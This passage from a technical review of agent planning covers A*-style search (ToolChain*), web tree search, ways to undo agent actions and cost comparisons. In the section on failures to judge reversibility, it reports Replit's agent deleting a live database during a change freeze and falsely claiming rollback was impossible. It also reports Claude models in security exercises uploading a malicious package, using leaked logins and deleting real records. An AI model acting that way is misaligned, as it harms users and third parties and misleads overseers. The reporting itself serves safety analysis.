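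3. **Update.** The program calculates the cost of each new node and adds it to the list of candidates.

The cost has the usual A\* form, $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$. Here $g$ is the cost of the sequence so far and $h$ is the estimated cost of finishing it:

$$g(n) = \sum_{i} (1-m_i)^{\alpha}(1-c_i)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad h(n) = (1-x_n)^{\beta}(1-y_n)^{1-\beta}.$$

The sum covers every action on the path to $n$. The other symbols are exact scores for the four terms introduced earlier, and a higher score means a lower cost:

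- $m_i$ is the similarity to remembered plans. The program finds the longest series of actions that the current plan shares, in the same order, with a plan in memory, and divides its length by that of the shorter plan. The best match counts.
- $c_i$ is the share of the ten samples that proposed this action.
- $x_n$ is the action's typical position in remembered plans, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the action isn't in memory, the program uses the most similar one that is.
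- $y_n$ is the share of an imagined plan that the agent has completed. The model imagines the remaining steps, and the program divides the number of steps so far by the total. Zhuang and colleagues chose this because models that estimate the remaining cost directly tend to be overconfident.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 by default, so each product becomes a square root. Suppose the model proposes two first actions for the trip: checking Tuesday rooms (node A) and checking Wednesday rooms (node B). With invented scores, the costs could be:

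| Node | Similarity $m$ | Share of samples $c$ | Cost of this step | Cost so far $g$ | Estimate $h$ | Total $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.60 | √(0.36 × 0.40) = 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| Best child of A | 0.20 | 0.20 | √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 1.68 |

The search extends A first because its total of 0.99 is lower than B's 1.28. But the model produces no clear continuation from A, and none of its proposals closely resembles a plan in memory. Even the best one raises the total to 1.68, so the search returns to B. This trace-back happens during planning, before any tool has run.

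If all ten samples agree on a step, $c_i$ is 1 and the formula gives the step a cost of zero, even if it looks unlike every remembered plan. A mistake that the model makes in all ten samples therefore also has zero cost.

Zhuang and colleagues preferred A\* to MCTS because MCTS has to simulate each plan to the end, which takes many model calls, while A\* needs only one call to propose the next actions. A\* saves less than this suggests, because the model also has to imagine the remaining steps. It also depends on a good estimate of the remaining cost. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes MCTS as particularly suitable for language models because accurate estimates are hard to define.

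### Results on tool use

Zhuang and colleagues tested ToolChain\* on 390 tasks in four environments from ToolBench, a different test set from the ToolBench that Qin and colleagues built. The table shows success rates averaged over the four environments. The MCTS method is the one from RAP.

| Method | Type | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | Open-loop | 59.2% | 70.0% |
| ReAct | Step modification | 59.3% | 69.6% |
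| AdaPlanner | Plan revision | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | Search | 59.5% | 69.9% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | Search | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| MCTS | Search | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| ToolChain\* | Search | 68.5% | 74.7% |

ToolChain\* had the highest average with both models, though its lead over AdaPlanner and MCTS was only 2.6 points with GPT-4. Both versions of Tree of Thoughts also search, but they did only about as well as GPT alone, so how a method scores its branches seems to matter more than whether it has them.

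The results also differed between environments. Here are the GPT-3.5 figures for three of the methods:

| Environment | Functions | AdaPlanner | MCTS | ToolChain\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home search | 15 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Trip booking | 20 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Virtual home | 40 | 20.7% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Google Sheets | 108 | 55.7% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

Apart from ToolChain\*, closed-loop methods usually did better on home search and trip booking, while search methods usually did better on the other two environments. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the first result to precise error messages, such as the name of a function that doesn't exist, which a closed-loop agent can use to correct its plan. They attribute the second to the larger number of functions in the other environments, which makes exploring alternatives more useful. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment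 can't separate them, because the environments with precise errors also have the fewest functions.

To see which parts of the cost function mattered, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of ToolChain\* with GPT-3.5 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 68.5% |
| Without similarity to remembered plans | 65.5% |
| Without agreement between samples | 61.7% |
| Without position in remembered plans | 65.0% |
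| Without the imagined plan | 61.8% |
| Without $g$, the cost so far | 40.3% |
| Without $h$, the estimate | 62.3% |

Without $g$, the search favors plans that look nearly finished, so it tends to pick the shortest ones. Removing $g$ lowered the success rate on trip booking from 90.8% to 34.9%.

The two parts that use memory contribute less than the other two, but removing either one leaves ToolChain\* barely ahead of MCTS, at 64.8%. Its lead could therefore come from the memory as much as from A\*. To add to this memory, a deployed agent would need to tell which of its plans had succeeded.

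ToolChain\* ran without a memory in the maths tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 77.0% with GPT-3.5, compared with 74.7% for MCTS and 76.1% for self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. On 100 hard problems, ToolChain\* scored 52%, self-consistency 47% and MCTS 27%. So the search can help without remembered plans, but its lead over self-consistency is small on ordinary problems.

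ToolChain\* was also faster than other search methods. Zhuang and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5 on the tool-use tasks, it was 37.2% faster than breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, the next fastest, and 416% faster than MCTS. If "416% faster" means a 416% gain in speed, ToolChain\* took about a fifth as long as MCTS. The abstract gives a larger figure, 7.35 times less time than the leading baselines. ToolChain\* took about as long as closed-loop methods but longer than open-loop ones, which Zhuang and colleagues list as a limitation.

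Search also does more to make plans executable than to make them achieve the goal. In a further test on the virtual home tasks, using a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained to choose the next action, ToolChain\* raised the share of executable plans from 56% to 96%, but the share that achieved the goal rose only from 25.3% to 30.0%. *ToolGate* (2026), which uses ToolChain\* as a baseline, makes the related criticism that ToolChain\* relies mainly on the language model's reasoning, with no formal constraints on what a call must achieve.

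### The claim of globally optimal plans

Zhuang and colleagues state that ToolChain\* effectively searches for "globally optimal solutions". A\* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan in its tree only under certain conditions, mainly that $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost.

To see why, suppose that the cheapest plan costs $C^*$ and the search is about to return a more expensive plan costing $C$. Some node $n$ on the cheapest plan must still be waiting on the list. If $h$ doesn't overestimate, then

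$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \leq C^* < C,$$

so the search would have extended $n$ before it returned the expensive plan.

ToolChain\* does not ensure that this condition holds. In the example above, node B has a cost so far of 0.67 and an estimated remaining cost of 0.61. Suppose that all ten samples agree on every step after B. Those steps add no cost, so B leads to a complete plan with a cost of 0.67. Now suppose that A instead has a child that completes the plan and adds 0.62, for a total cost of 1.00. This is less than B's estimated total of 1.28, so the search returns A's plan and never finds the one with a cost of 0.67.

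Setting $h$ to zero would remove this problem, because zero can't overestimate a cost that is never negative. The search would then find the lowest-cost plan in its tree if it ran for long enough. But the version without $h$ succeeded in 62.3% of tasks, compared with 68.5% for the complete version. A step limit may explain some of this difference. Even the lowest-cost plan can be wrong, though, because the cost only reflects how familiar a plan looks and how consistently the model proposes it.

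The guarantee would also cover only actions the model proposed. If none of the ten samples at a node contains the right call, the tree doesn't contain the best plan.

### Search with newer models

Search still helps some models that reason at length before they act. In *HyperMCTS*, Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on travel and shopping tasks with Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both in thinking mode. RAP and LATS had completion rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ReAct's, but they required many model calls. On the shopping tasks, RAP needed about 144 calls per task with Qwen3.6-27B.

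HyperMCTS lets an attempt on one branch guide the choice on another that combines the same actions. Ordinary MCTS keeps separate scores for booking the Tuesday train and then a hotel, and for making the same bookings in the opposite order. HyperMCTS also keeps a shared score for the combination. Adding shared scores to the same search raised average accuracy from 38.2% to 47.3% with Qwen3.6-27B and from 35.7% to 41.5% with Sonnet 4.6. Sharing works less well when the order of the actions affects the result.

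Searching within one sub-goal at a time also reduces the work. With three possible actions per step, a 12-step task has 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. If the agent can settle each sub-goal separately, splitting the task into three sub-goals of four steps each leaves only 3 × 3⁴ = 243. Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, tried this on 100 ALFWorld tasks with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct completed 19% of the tasks, sub-goals without search 24%, MCTS without sub-goals 28%, and sub-goals with MCTS 65%. They don't report how much computation each method used, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

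This division wouldn't suit the trip, where the train and the hotel share a date and a budget.

A larger search helps little if the model keeps proposing the same action. Li and Tao (2026) found in *LiTS* that when the number of possible actions is unlimited, the main bottleneck is the variety of the model's proposals rather than the quality of the scores. In ToolChain\*, ten identical samples would leave the search with a single branch, and the cost function would assign it a cost of zero.

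Even if the correct plan is in the tree, the agent may not choose it. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two small models plan disaster-response tasks with 26 tools. One method was called a tree search, but its later proposals didn't depend on earlier ones, and it found correct plans about as often as independent samples with the same prompt did. Each method produced many candidate plans for a task and returned the most common one. In every set of results, this discarded a correct plan in 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks.

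These were mostly real planning errors. Of 60 winning plans the researchers examined, 57 used a wrong tool or passed the wrong information between steps. In one task, 22 samples chose a tool that assesses damage to buildings, while only two chose the correct one, which detects changes between images. ToolChain\* also rewards agreement between samples, so it probably has the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues had a language model read the tool descriptions and choose among the three most common plans, but it corrected 90 wrong choices and overturned 175 correct ones. They note that a verifier that can run the plans might do better. For actions such as booking a train, though, running several plans to compare them would require a simulator or a way to undo each attempt.

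## Undoing actions already taken

A search program can drop a branch by deleting text, but in case C of the trip, the agent has already paid for the Tuesday train, and deleting the text doesn't cancel the booking. If the shortened history doesn't mention the ticket, the model will plan as though it still had 300 to spend, and the trip will cost 370.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes this problem using two states. The epistemic state is the contents of the agent's context, which a harness can always roll back by cutting text. The world state is what the agent's actions have changed outside that context, and some of those changes are permanent.

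A harness can also repeat an action by accident. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves a workflow's progress at set points. When it resumes from an earlier point, it runs all the later steps again, including their tool calls, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which compares 12 checkpoint systems. If the saved point comes before the train booking, the agent buys a second ticket.

### Four ways to go back

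The table lists four methods, from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a sandbox | An isolated copy of the environment that the developer can rebuild | Anything that got out of the copy, such as an email or a payment |
| Restore a checkpoint | A saved state that covers everything the agent changed | Changes outside the saved state |
| Replay actions from the start | A reset, a record of the actions, and an environment that responds the same way each time | The same as a reset, plus any differences in the second run |
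| Take a compensating action | A function that offsets the first action, and the right inputs for it | Fees, records, and whatever other people did in the meantime |

A reset is the most thorough way to undo actions because it also removes changes that nobody noticed. For the trip, it would require a copy of the railway's booking system, and a ticket booked in the copy would not be valid for travel.

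A checkpoint can miss part of a sandbox's state, which *DeltaBox* (2026) divides into files and the memory of running programs. If an agent changes a settings file and starts a server, restoring only the file leaves the server running with the new settings. *TenonAgent* (2026) avoids this by rebuilding a sandbox only between actions, and only if no later action needs a program that is still running. Otherwise it keeps the sandbox open.

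Restoring a checkpoint can also remove changes that should be kept. If a shop's agent restores a shared database to its state on Monday, it deletes the orders customers placed on Tuesday. Compensating actions avoid this because they target one change at a time, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that they may need coordination when several agents act at once.

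None of the four methods can make people forget what they have read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of a deleted public message that its readers still remember. In the trip example, the colleague may have already arranged a Tuesday meeting when a correction arrives.

### Searching on copies of websites

The best-known early attempt at trace-back on websites used resets and replay. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, worked with copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites that they could restart at will. Their search went as follows:

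1. GPT-4o proposes an action 20 times, and the program keeps up to five of the most common proposals.
2. The program carries out each one on the copy, which leads to a new page.
3. GPT-4o looks at screenshots and judges whether the agent has finished, is on track or has failed. The program averages 20 of these judgements into a score.
4. The program continues from the most promising page. If that page is on another branch, the program resets the site and repeats the actions that led there.
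5. When a page scores high enough, or after 20 rounds, the agent goes to the best page found.

The browser's back button would have been simpler than step 4, but it can lose text the agent has typed or the agent's position on the page.

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. People complete 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of the WebArena tasks.

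Koh and colleagues also checked whether the gain came just from having more attempts. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. When it made several complete attempts and the same scoring method picked the best, success levelled off at about 30%. A search with five rounds, which took about as much computation as five complete attempts, reached 32%, and 20 rounds reached 37%. Returning to a promising page therefore seems to work better than starting again. Replacing GPT-4o's scores with a perfect judge would have raised the result to 43.5%, which suggests that many of the remaining failures had other causes.

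The search could need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without it. It also relied on the reset to remove unwanted effects. On a real shopping site, the program would place an order just to see the next page. For use on real sites, Koh and colleagues propose a classifier that recognizes destructive actions and keeps the search from taking them.

### Predicting the result before acting

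In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe WebDreamer, which avoids most of this exploration by having a language model predict what each action would do. The model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each of the rest, it writes a short description of how the page would change, and GPT-4o scores the predicted progress. The agent carries out only the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page, and repeats the process.

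They compared WebDreamer with an agent that chose actions without predicting their results and with the tree search from Koh and colleagues. All three used GPT-4o. The last two rows show tests on real websites, where tree search wasn't feasible because nobody could reset the sites.

| Measure | Step by step | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 233 VisualWebArena tasks | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
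| Actions per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per shopping task | 88 | 786 | 179 |
| Success on Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | – | 37.0% |
| Success on Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | – | 25.0% |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer solved about six fewer tasks than tree search and took roughly a quarter of the time. When Gu and colleagues removed WebDreamer's predictions and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of its improvement over the step-by-step agent disappeared.

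Predicting two or three actions ahead worked less well than predicting one. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every branch looked promising. This seriously limits the approach in case B of the trip, where the agent has to look beyond the train booking. In case C, even a long simulation would probably fail, because the model has no information suggesting that the room is gone.

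Later work has looked for ways to get the same benefit with less computation. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent a memory of its earlier experience on websites. With the same model and far fewer tokens, this agent did better on VisualWebArena than the 2024 tree search. *WebOperator* (2025) reduces the search itself, using three branches per page and allowing 20 search steps for a whole task, whereas the 2024 method allowed up to 20 rounds before each action. ARTIS, which Xu and colleagues describe in their survey of multi-tool agents, explores high-risk actions in an internal simulator before committing to them.

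### Pairing each action with its reversal

On a live site, an agent usually has to rely on compensating actions. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, a program that sits between the model and its tools and is meant to provide a way to undo every action.

GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to databases and files. With versioning, the program holds a database change open until the user accepts it, or records file changes with Git, a version-control system. Versioning reliably restores the earlier state, but an open database change can make other users wait, and Git covers only the folder it was set up in. With reversal, the model writes a second command to cancel the first. To test the two commands, GoEX has the model create a small mock database, runs both commands on it, and compares the contents before and after. Because the model writes both the commands and the test, the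 same misunderstanding may affect them all.

For web services, GoEX keeps a list of known ways to undo actions and asks the model to write any that are missing. It records whether each new one worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. One mistake is acceptable for a chat message but not for a large payment.

Some actions can't be undone. For these, GoEX gives the agent access only to services named in the user's request. In the trip example, the request mentions email, so the agent can use email and could still send a false itinerary.

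Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply an older idea from databases, the saga, to groups of agents. A saga divides a long job into transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and gives each one a compensating transaction $C_i$. If $T_j$ fails, the program runs the compensations for everything before it, in reverse order:

$$T_1, \dots, T_{j-1}, \; T_j \text{ fails}, \; C_{j-1}, \dots, C_1.$$

The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Before booking anything, the system pairs each reservation with its cancellation, including any fee. It stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the total spent so far outside the model's context, so that they remain available. After a failure, it cancels bookings, replans the affected part and shows the user the new plan.

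This suits case C well, because the program cancels the Tuesday train before the agent books Wednesday. In case A, strictly following the saga would be a mistake, because another hotel has a room and the agent doesn't need to cancel anything. If the program cancels the train and the agent buys the same ticket again, the total rises from 290 to 320, which is over budget. An agent should look for another way to complete the trip before compensating.

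Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. The puzzles require keeping track of constraints but not cancelling real bookings. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts to find the right cancellation function and its inputs, and that the model may invent either. A developer can reduce this risk by specifying the cancellation function for each tool in advance.

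### Delaying what an agent can't reverse

Several designs from 2026 distinguish between changes that a program can roll back and changes that it should delay. *Cordon* (2026) rolls back local changes, such as edited files, but holds messages and network requests until they pass a check. According to *Janus* (2026), Atomix holds irreversible effects until the end of a transaction and compensates for the others in reverse order of dependency.

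In the trip example, such a system would hold the email until both bookings had succeeded. Trying to book the hotel first would also help, because the agent would discover that no room was available before it had paid for anything. If the hotel booking succeeded and the train was then full, the agent could cancel the room, ideally free of charge.

These designs depend on knowing which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* defines five classes of action, R0 to R4, and its program requires approval for R2 to R4 by default. The class depends on what the developer declares. A declaration may assume that backups exist, but the program doesn't create them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a preview that shows the user what a rollback would restore and marks the effects that can't be compensated for automatically.

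An agent can also be unsure whether there is anything to undo. If the reply to a booking request gets lost, the railway may or may not have sold the ticket. Trying again could buy a second one, while assuming success could leave the traveler without a seat. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery from such problems by pairing each normal run with one in which a fault occurs. On its 12 test tasks, the systems passed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where they passed, they recovered from the fault in the matching run only 46.7% of the time.

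Looking up the state of the remote system before doing anything else may prevent many of these failures. In a scripted trial on two of the benchmark's tasks, the program did this and correctly avoided a repeat request in all 40 simulated cases. For the trip, the program would look up existing bookings before trying to book or cancel again.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

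### What coding agents restore

Coding agents can undo their actions more easily than agents that book travel, because most of their work is in files. But the word "checkpoint" covers different things in different products. The table compares Claude Code with Replit, an online service for building apps, and with two research agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The Replit entry is based on documentation that The Stack quoted in its report on a 2025 incident, and the last row is based on *DeltaBox*.

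| System | What going back restores | What it can leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, databases, outside services |
| Replit | The app, its database and the conversation with the AI | Effects outside Replit, such as emails the app has sent |
| SWE-agent and OpenHands | Files in the project | Running programs |

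Replit's rollback covers more than Claude Code's, but it discards the conversation, so the agent may lose what it learned from its mistake. A user who rolls back because of a mistake can make up for this by telling the agent what went wrong before it tries again.

### Two failures to judge what was reversible

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was testing the product. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

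Lemkin got the data back, though many accounts treat the loss as permanent. The agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but in posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked. If he had believed the false report and given up, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. After a failure like this, users should check the product's documentation and try the recovery tool, whatever the agent tells them. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

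The opposite error is to treat a real environment as one that can be reset. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers ran it. These probably belonged to security companies that test new packages in sandboxes, but one of them leaked its login details, and the model used those details to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but that didn't undo its effects on the computers that had already run it. Resetting the company's sandbox wouldn't have made the leaked login details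 secret again either.

The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the same model, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

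A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behavior, though. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

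Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records without considering whether it had permission.

A developer therefore can't make an environment resettable by describing it as a simulation in the prompt. The network settings have to block access to real systems, and someone has to test that they do. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

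## Comparing accuracy and cost on equal terms

In many published comparisons, one agent gets more tokens, time or attempts than another. LATS doubled ReAct's score on HotpotQA, for example, but it also called the model far more often. A fair comparison has to control for these differences, or at least measure them.

### Input tokens

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that most of the tokens a web agent uses are input, because the harness resends the instructions and history with every call.

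Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens, each step adds 500 tokens to the history, and a task needs ten steps and a final answer. A step-by-step agent calls the model 11 times. The model reads 2,000 tokens in the first call, 2,500 in the second and 7,000 in the last, for a total of 49,500 over all 11 calls.

An agent that writes a full plan calls the model twice. It reads 2,000 tokens to write the plan and 7,000 to write the final answer, or 9,000 in total. If it also revises the plan once after step five, the extra call reads 4,500 tokens and the total rises to 13,500.

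For a prompt of $P$ tokens and $n$ steps that add $s$ tokens each, the totals are

$$\text{step by step: } (n+1)P + s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{full plan: } 2P + sn.$$

The step-by-step total grows with the square of $n$ because the model rereads old results. It reads the result of step 1 ten times, the result of step 2 nine times, and so on. With 20 steps, the step-by-step agent reads 147,000 tokens, about three times as many as with ten, while the full plan uses 14,000.

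This matters because the step-by-step loop is common. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes it as the basis of many current coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

Prompt caching makes rereading much cheaper. The provider stores its computations for text the model has already read and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. The table applies these prices to the example, assuming the harness stores all new text. The last two columns give the costs as equivalent numbers of tokens at the normal price.

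| Agent | Tokens read | Cost with reads at 1/10 | Cost with reads at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 49,500 | 13,000 | 9,800 |
| Full plan | 9,000 | 8,950 | 8,800 |
| Full plan, one revision | 13,500 | 9,400 | 8,900 |

Without caching, the step-by-step agent's input costs 5.5 times as much as the full plan's. With caching, it costs about 1.5 times as much, or 1.1 times at the lower price. Otani and colleagues measured ratios of 1.3 to 4.7 in tokens, so the difference in price could be much smaller.

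These savings depend on the cache still being valid. If a tool or a person takes more than five minutes to respond, there may be a charge for storing the whole history again. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal input price. If a harness shortens or edits an old result, the cache also can't be used from that point on, because the new request no longer matches the stored text.

### Calls, time and energy

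Caching doesn't reduce the number of times an agent has to wait for the model. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured calls, time and energy for several agent designs, using Llama 3.1 models on rented servers. On average, agents with tools called the model 9.2 times as often as a method that reasons once and answers, and LATS made 71 calls per request.

The model took 69% of the total time and the tools took 30%. An agent can rarely overlap the two, because the model has to choose a call before the tool can run, and usually needs the result before it can choose the next call. A call to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds on average, while a call to a local copy of an online shop took as little as 0.02 seconds. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent takes, as *Timely Machine* (2026) also points out.

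Caching shortened the agents' requests by only 16% on average, but it let a server shared by many users handle 5.6 times as many ReAct requests.

The best design also depended on the task. LLMCompiler, which plans its calls in advance, was more accurate and more efficient than ReAct on HotpotQA. But it made unnecessary calls and was less efficient on WebShop, where each click depends on the page before it.

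Kim and colleagues then measured how much energy two more elaborate agents used on HotpotQA. Reflexion restarts after a failed attempt, and LATS searches over branches. The table shows each agent's most accurate setting.

| Model | Agent | Accuracy | Time per question | GPU energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.5 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.8 Wh |
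| Llama 3.1 70B | Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.4 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.5 Wh |

With both models, LATS was more accurate than Reflexion and used about half as much energy. The small model with LATS came within two points of the large one's accuracy and used a seventh of the energy. But each accuracy figure comes from only 50 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

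The agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy as a single chatbot reply, which used 0.32 Wh with the small model and 2.55 Wh with the large one. This ratio probably overstates the difference in everyday use. The chatbot replied to ordinary messages instead of HotpotQA questions, and the agents used the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which took at least five minutes per question. Unlike commercial servers, these servers also didn't combine requests from different users. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a test in which energy per response fell by a factor of about 3.5 when a server handled 64 requests at once instead of four.

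However, these figures cover only the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), GPUs accounted for 55–59% of the whole machine's power. A coding agent in that study used about 830 Wh per task, and 63 times as much energy per token written as a busy server answering single requests. The paper's explanations are that a single agent gives the server no other requests to process at the same time, that the agent's history keeps growing, and that the machine uses power while tools run.

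More computation also brings smaller and smaller gains. At one point, Reflexion gained four percentage points of accuracy from 9 extra seconds per question, but later the same gain took 270 extra seconds. When Kim and colleagues raised ReAct's limit on steps, accuracy levelled off, but the slowest requests kept getting slower because a few tasks used every step allowed. A developer should therefore set the limit near the point where accuracy stops rising.

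Comparing designs at a single setting can mislead for the same reason. A better comparison runs each design at several settings, plots accuracy against cost, and discards any setting that another beats on both. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) traces the use of this approach for agents back to work from 2024.

### Four planning modes on the same tasks

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared four ways to organize an agent's work, which they call planning modes:

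- **Predefined:** the model writes a list of subtasks, and the agent works through it without changing it.
- **Sequential:** the agent does one subtask at a time, and the model can rewrite the rest of the list after each one.
- **Hierarchical:** the model splits the task into subgoals, splits those into smaller pieces where necessary, and hands each piece to a worker (another call to the same model).
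- **Search:** the model writes up to four different plans, and the agent runs each one from the start in a reset environment. A language model then scores the runs against a checklist and picks one.

The sequential mode is a form of plan revision, and the predefined mode is close to open-loop planning. The researchers ran every mode on every task, whether or not it suited the task. They also tested plain ReAct and ReAct prompted with a plan that the same model had written.

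Each comparison used the same model, tools and limit of 24 actions. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (134 tasks), Mind2Web (1,341), WebArena (204) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. The table shows the success rates for DeepSeek-V4, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
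|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.0% | 5.8% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| ReAct with a plan | 48.0% | 3.8% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 4.8% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 4.1% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | 91.8% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Giving ReAct a plan made little difference, changing its success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 points across all 12 combinations of model and test. The four modes varied much more. Search was the best mode in six combinations, hierarchical in five and predefined in one. The best modes usually beat ReAct by more on longer tasks.

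Sequential was never the best mode, even though it can revise the plan after every subtask. It beat predefined in seven of the 12 combinations. On ALFWorld it was ahead with all three models, by 3.5 to 11.2 points, which makes sense because the agent doesn't know where objects are until it looks. On SWE-bench it was behind predefined by 6.4 points with Qwen3.6 and 7.7 points with Gemma-4. The agents couldn't run any tests on SWE-bench, so the model had little evidence of whether an edit had worked when it revised the plan.

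Predefined also lets the worker depart from the fixed list of subtasks on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. The prompt tells the worker that its subtask is a "HINT" and that it should ignore the subtask if the task needs something else. The comparison with sequential therefore doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to follow a fixed plan exactly.

The ReAct baseline may be weaker than it could be. With ReAct, DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks, while PaLM-540B averaged 57% in 2022. PaLM-540B had worked examples in its prompt, and the limit of 24 actions may also have hurt DeepSeek-V4. A better prompt or a higher limit might reduce the lead of the other modes.

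The hierarchical and search modes generally called the model more often and generated more tokens than the other modes. More tokens didn't always lead to more completed tasks. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, search completed more tasks than hierarchical with fewer tokens. Oota and colleagues counted only the tokens the models generated, not the instructions the models had to read again with every extra call, so the study can't show which mode is the best value for money.

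### Repeated attempts

In what Oota and colleagues call search, the agent makes several complete attempts and keeps one. This is not trace-back, because the agent never returns to an earlier action to take another branch. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) draws a similar distinction between using extra computation on finished candidates and using it on unfinished ones that look promising. ToolChain\* and LATS use it on unfinished candidates.

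Repeated attempts raise the success rate of almost any agent. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

ReAct with DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 44% of the ALFWorld tasks. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed on 82% of the tasks, but the measured figure was 60%. Attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are hard for an agent every time. The agent also has to identify which attempt succeeded, and the judge used in search picked a successful one for only 52.6% of the tasks.

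That figure comes from a control for the extra attempts. Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times per task with two of the three models and used the search method's judge to choose among the runs.

| Test and model | One ReAct run | Three runs, judge chooses | Three runs, any success counts | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
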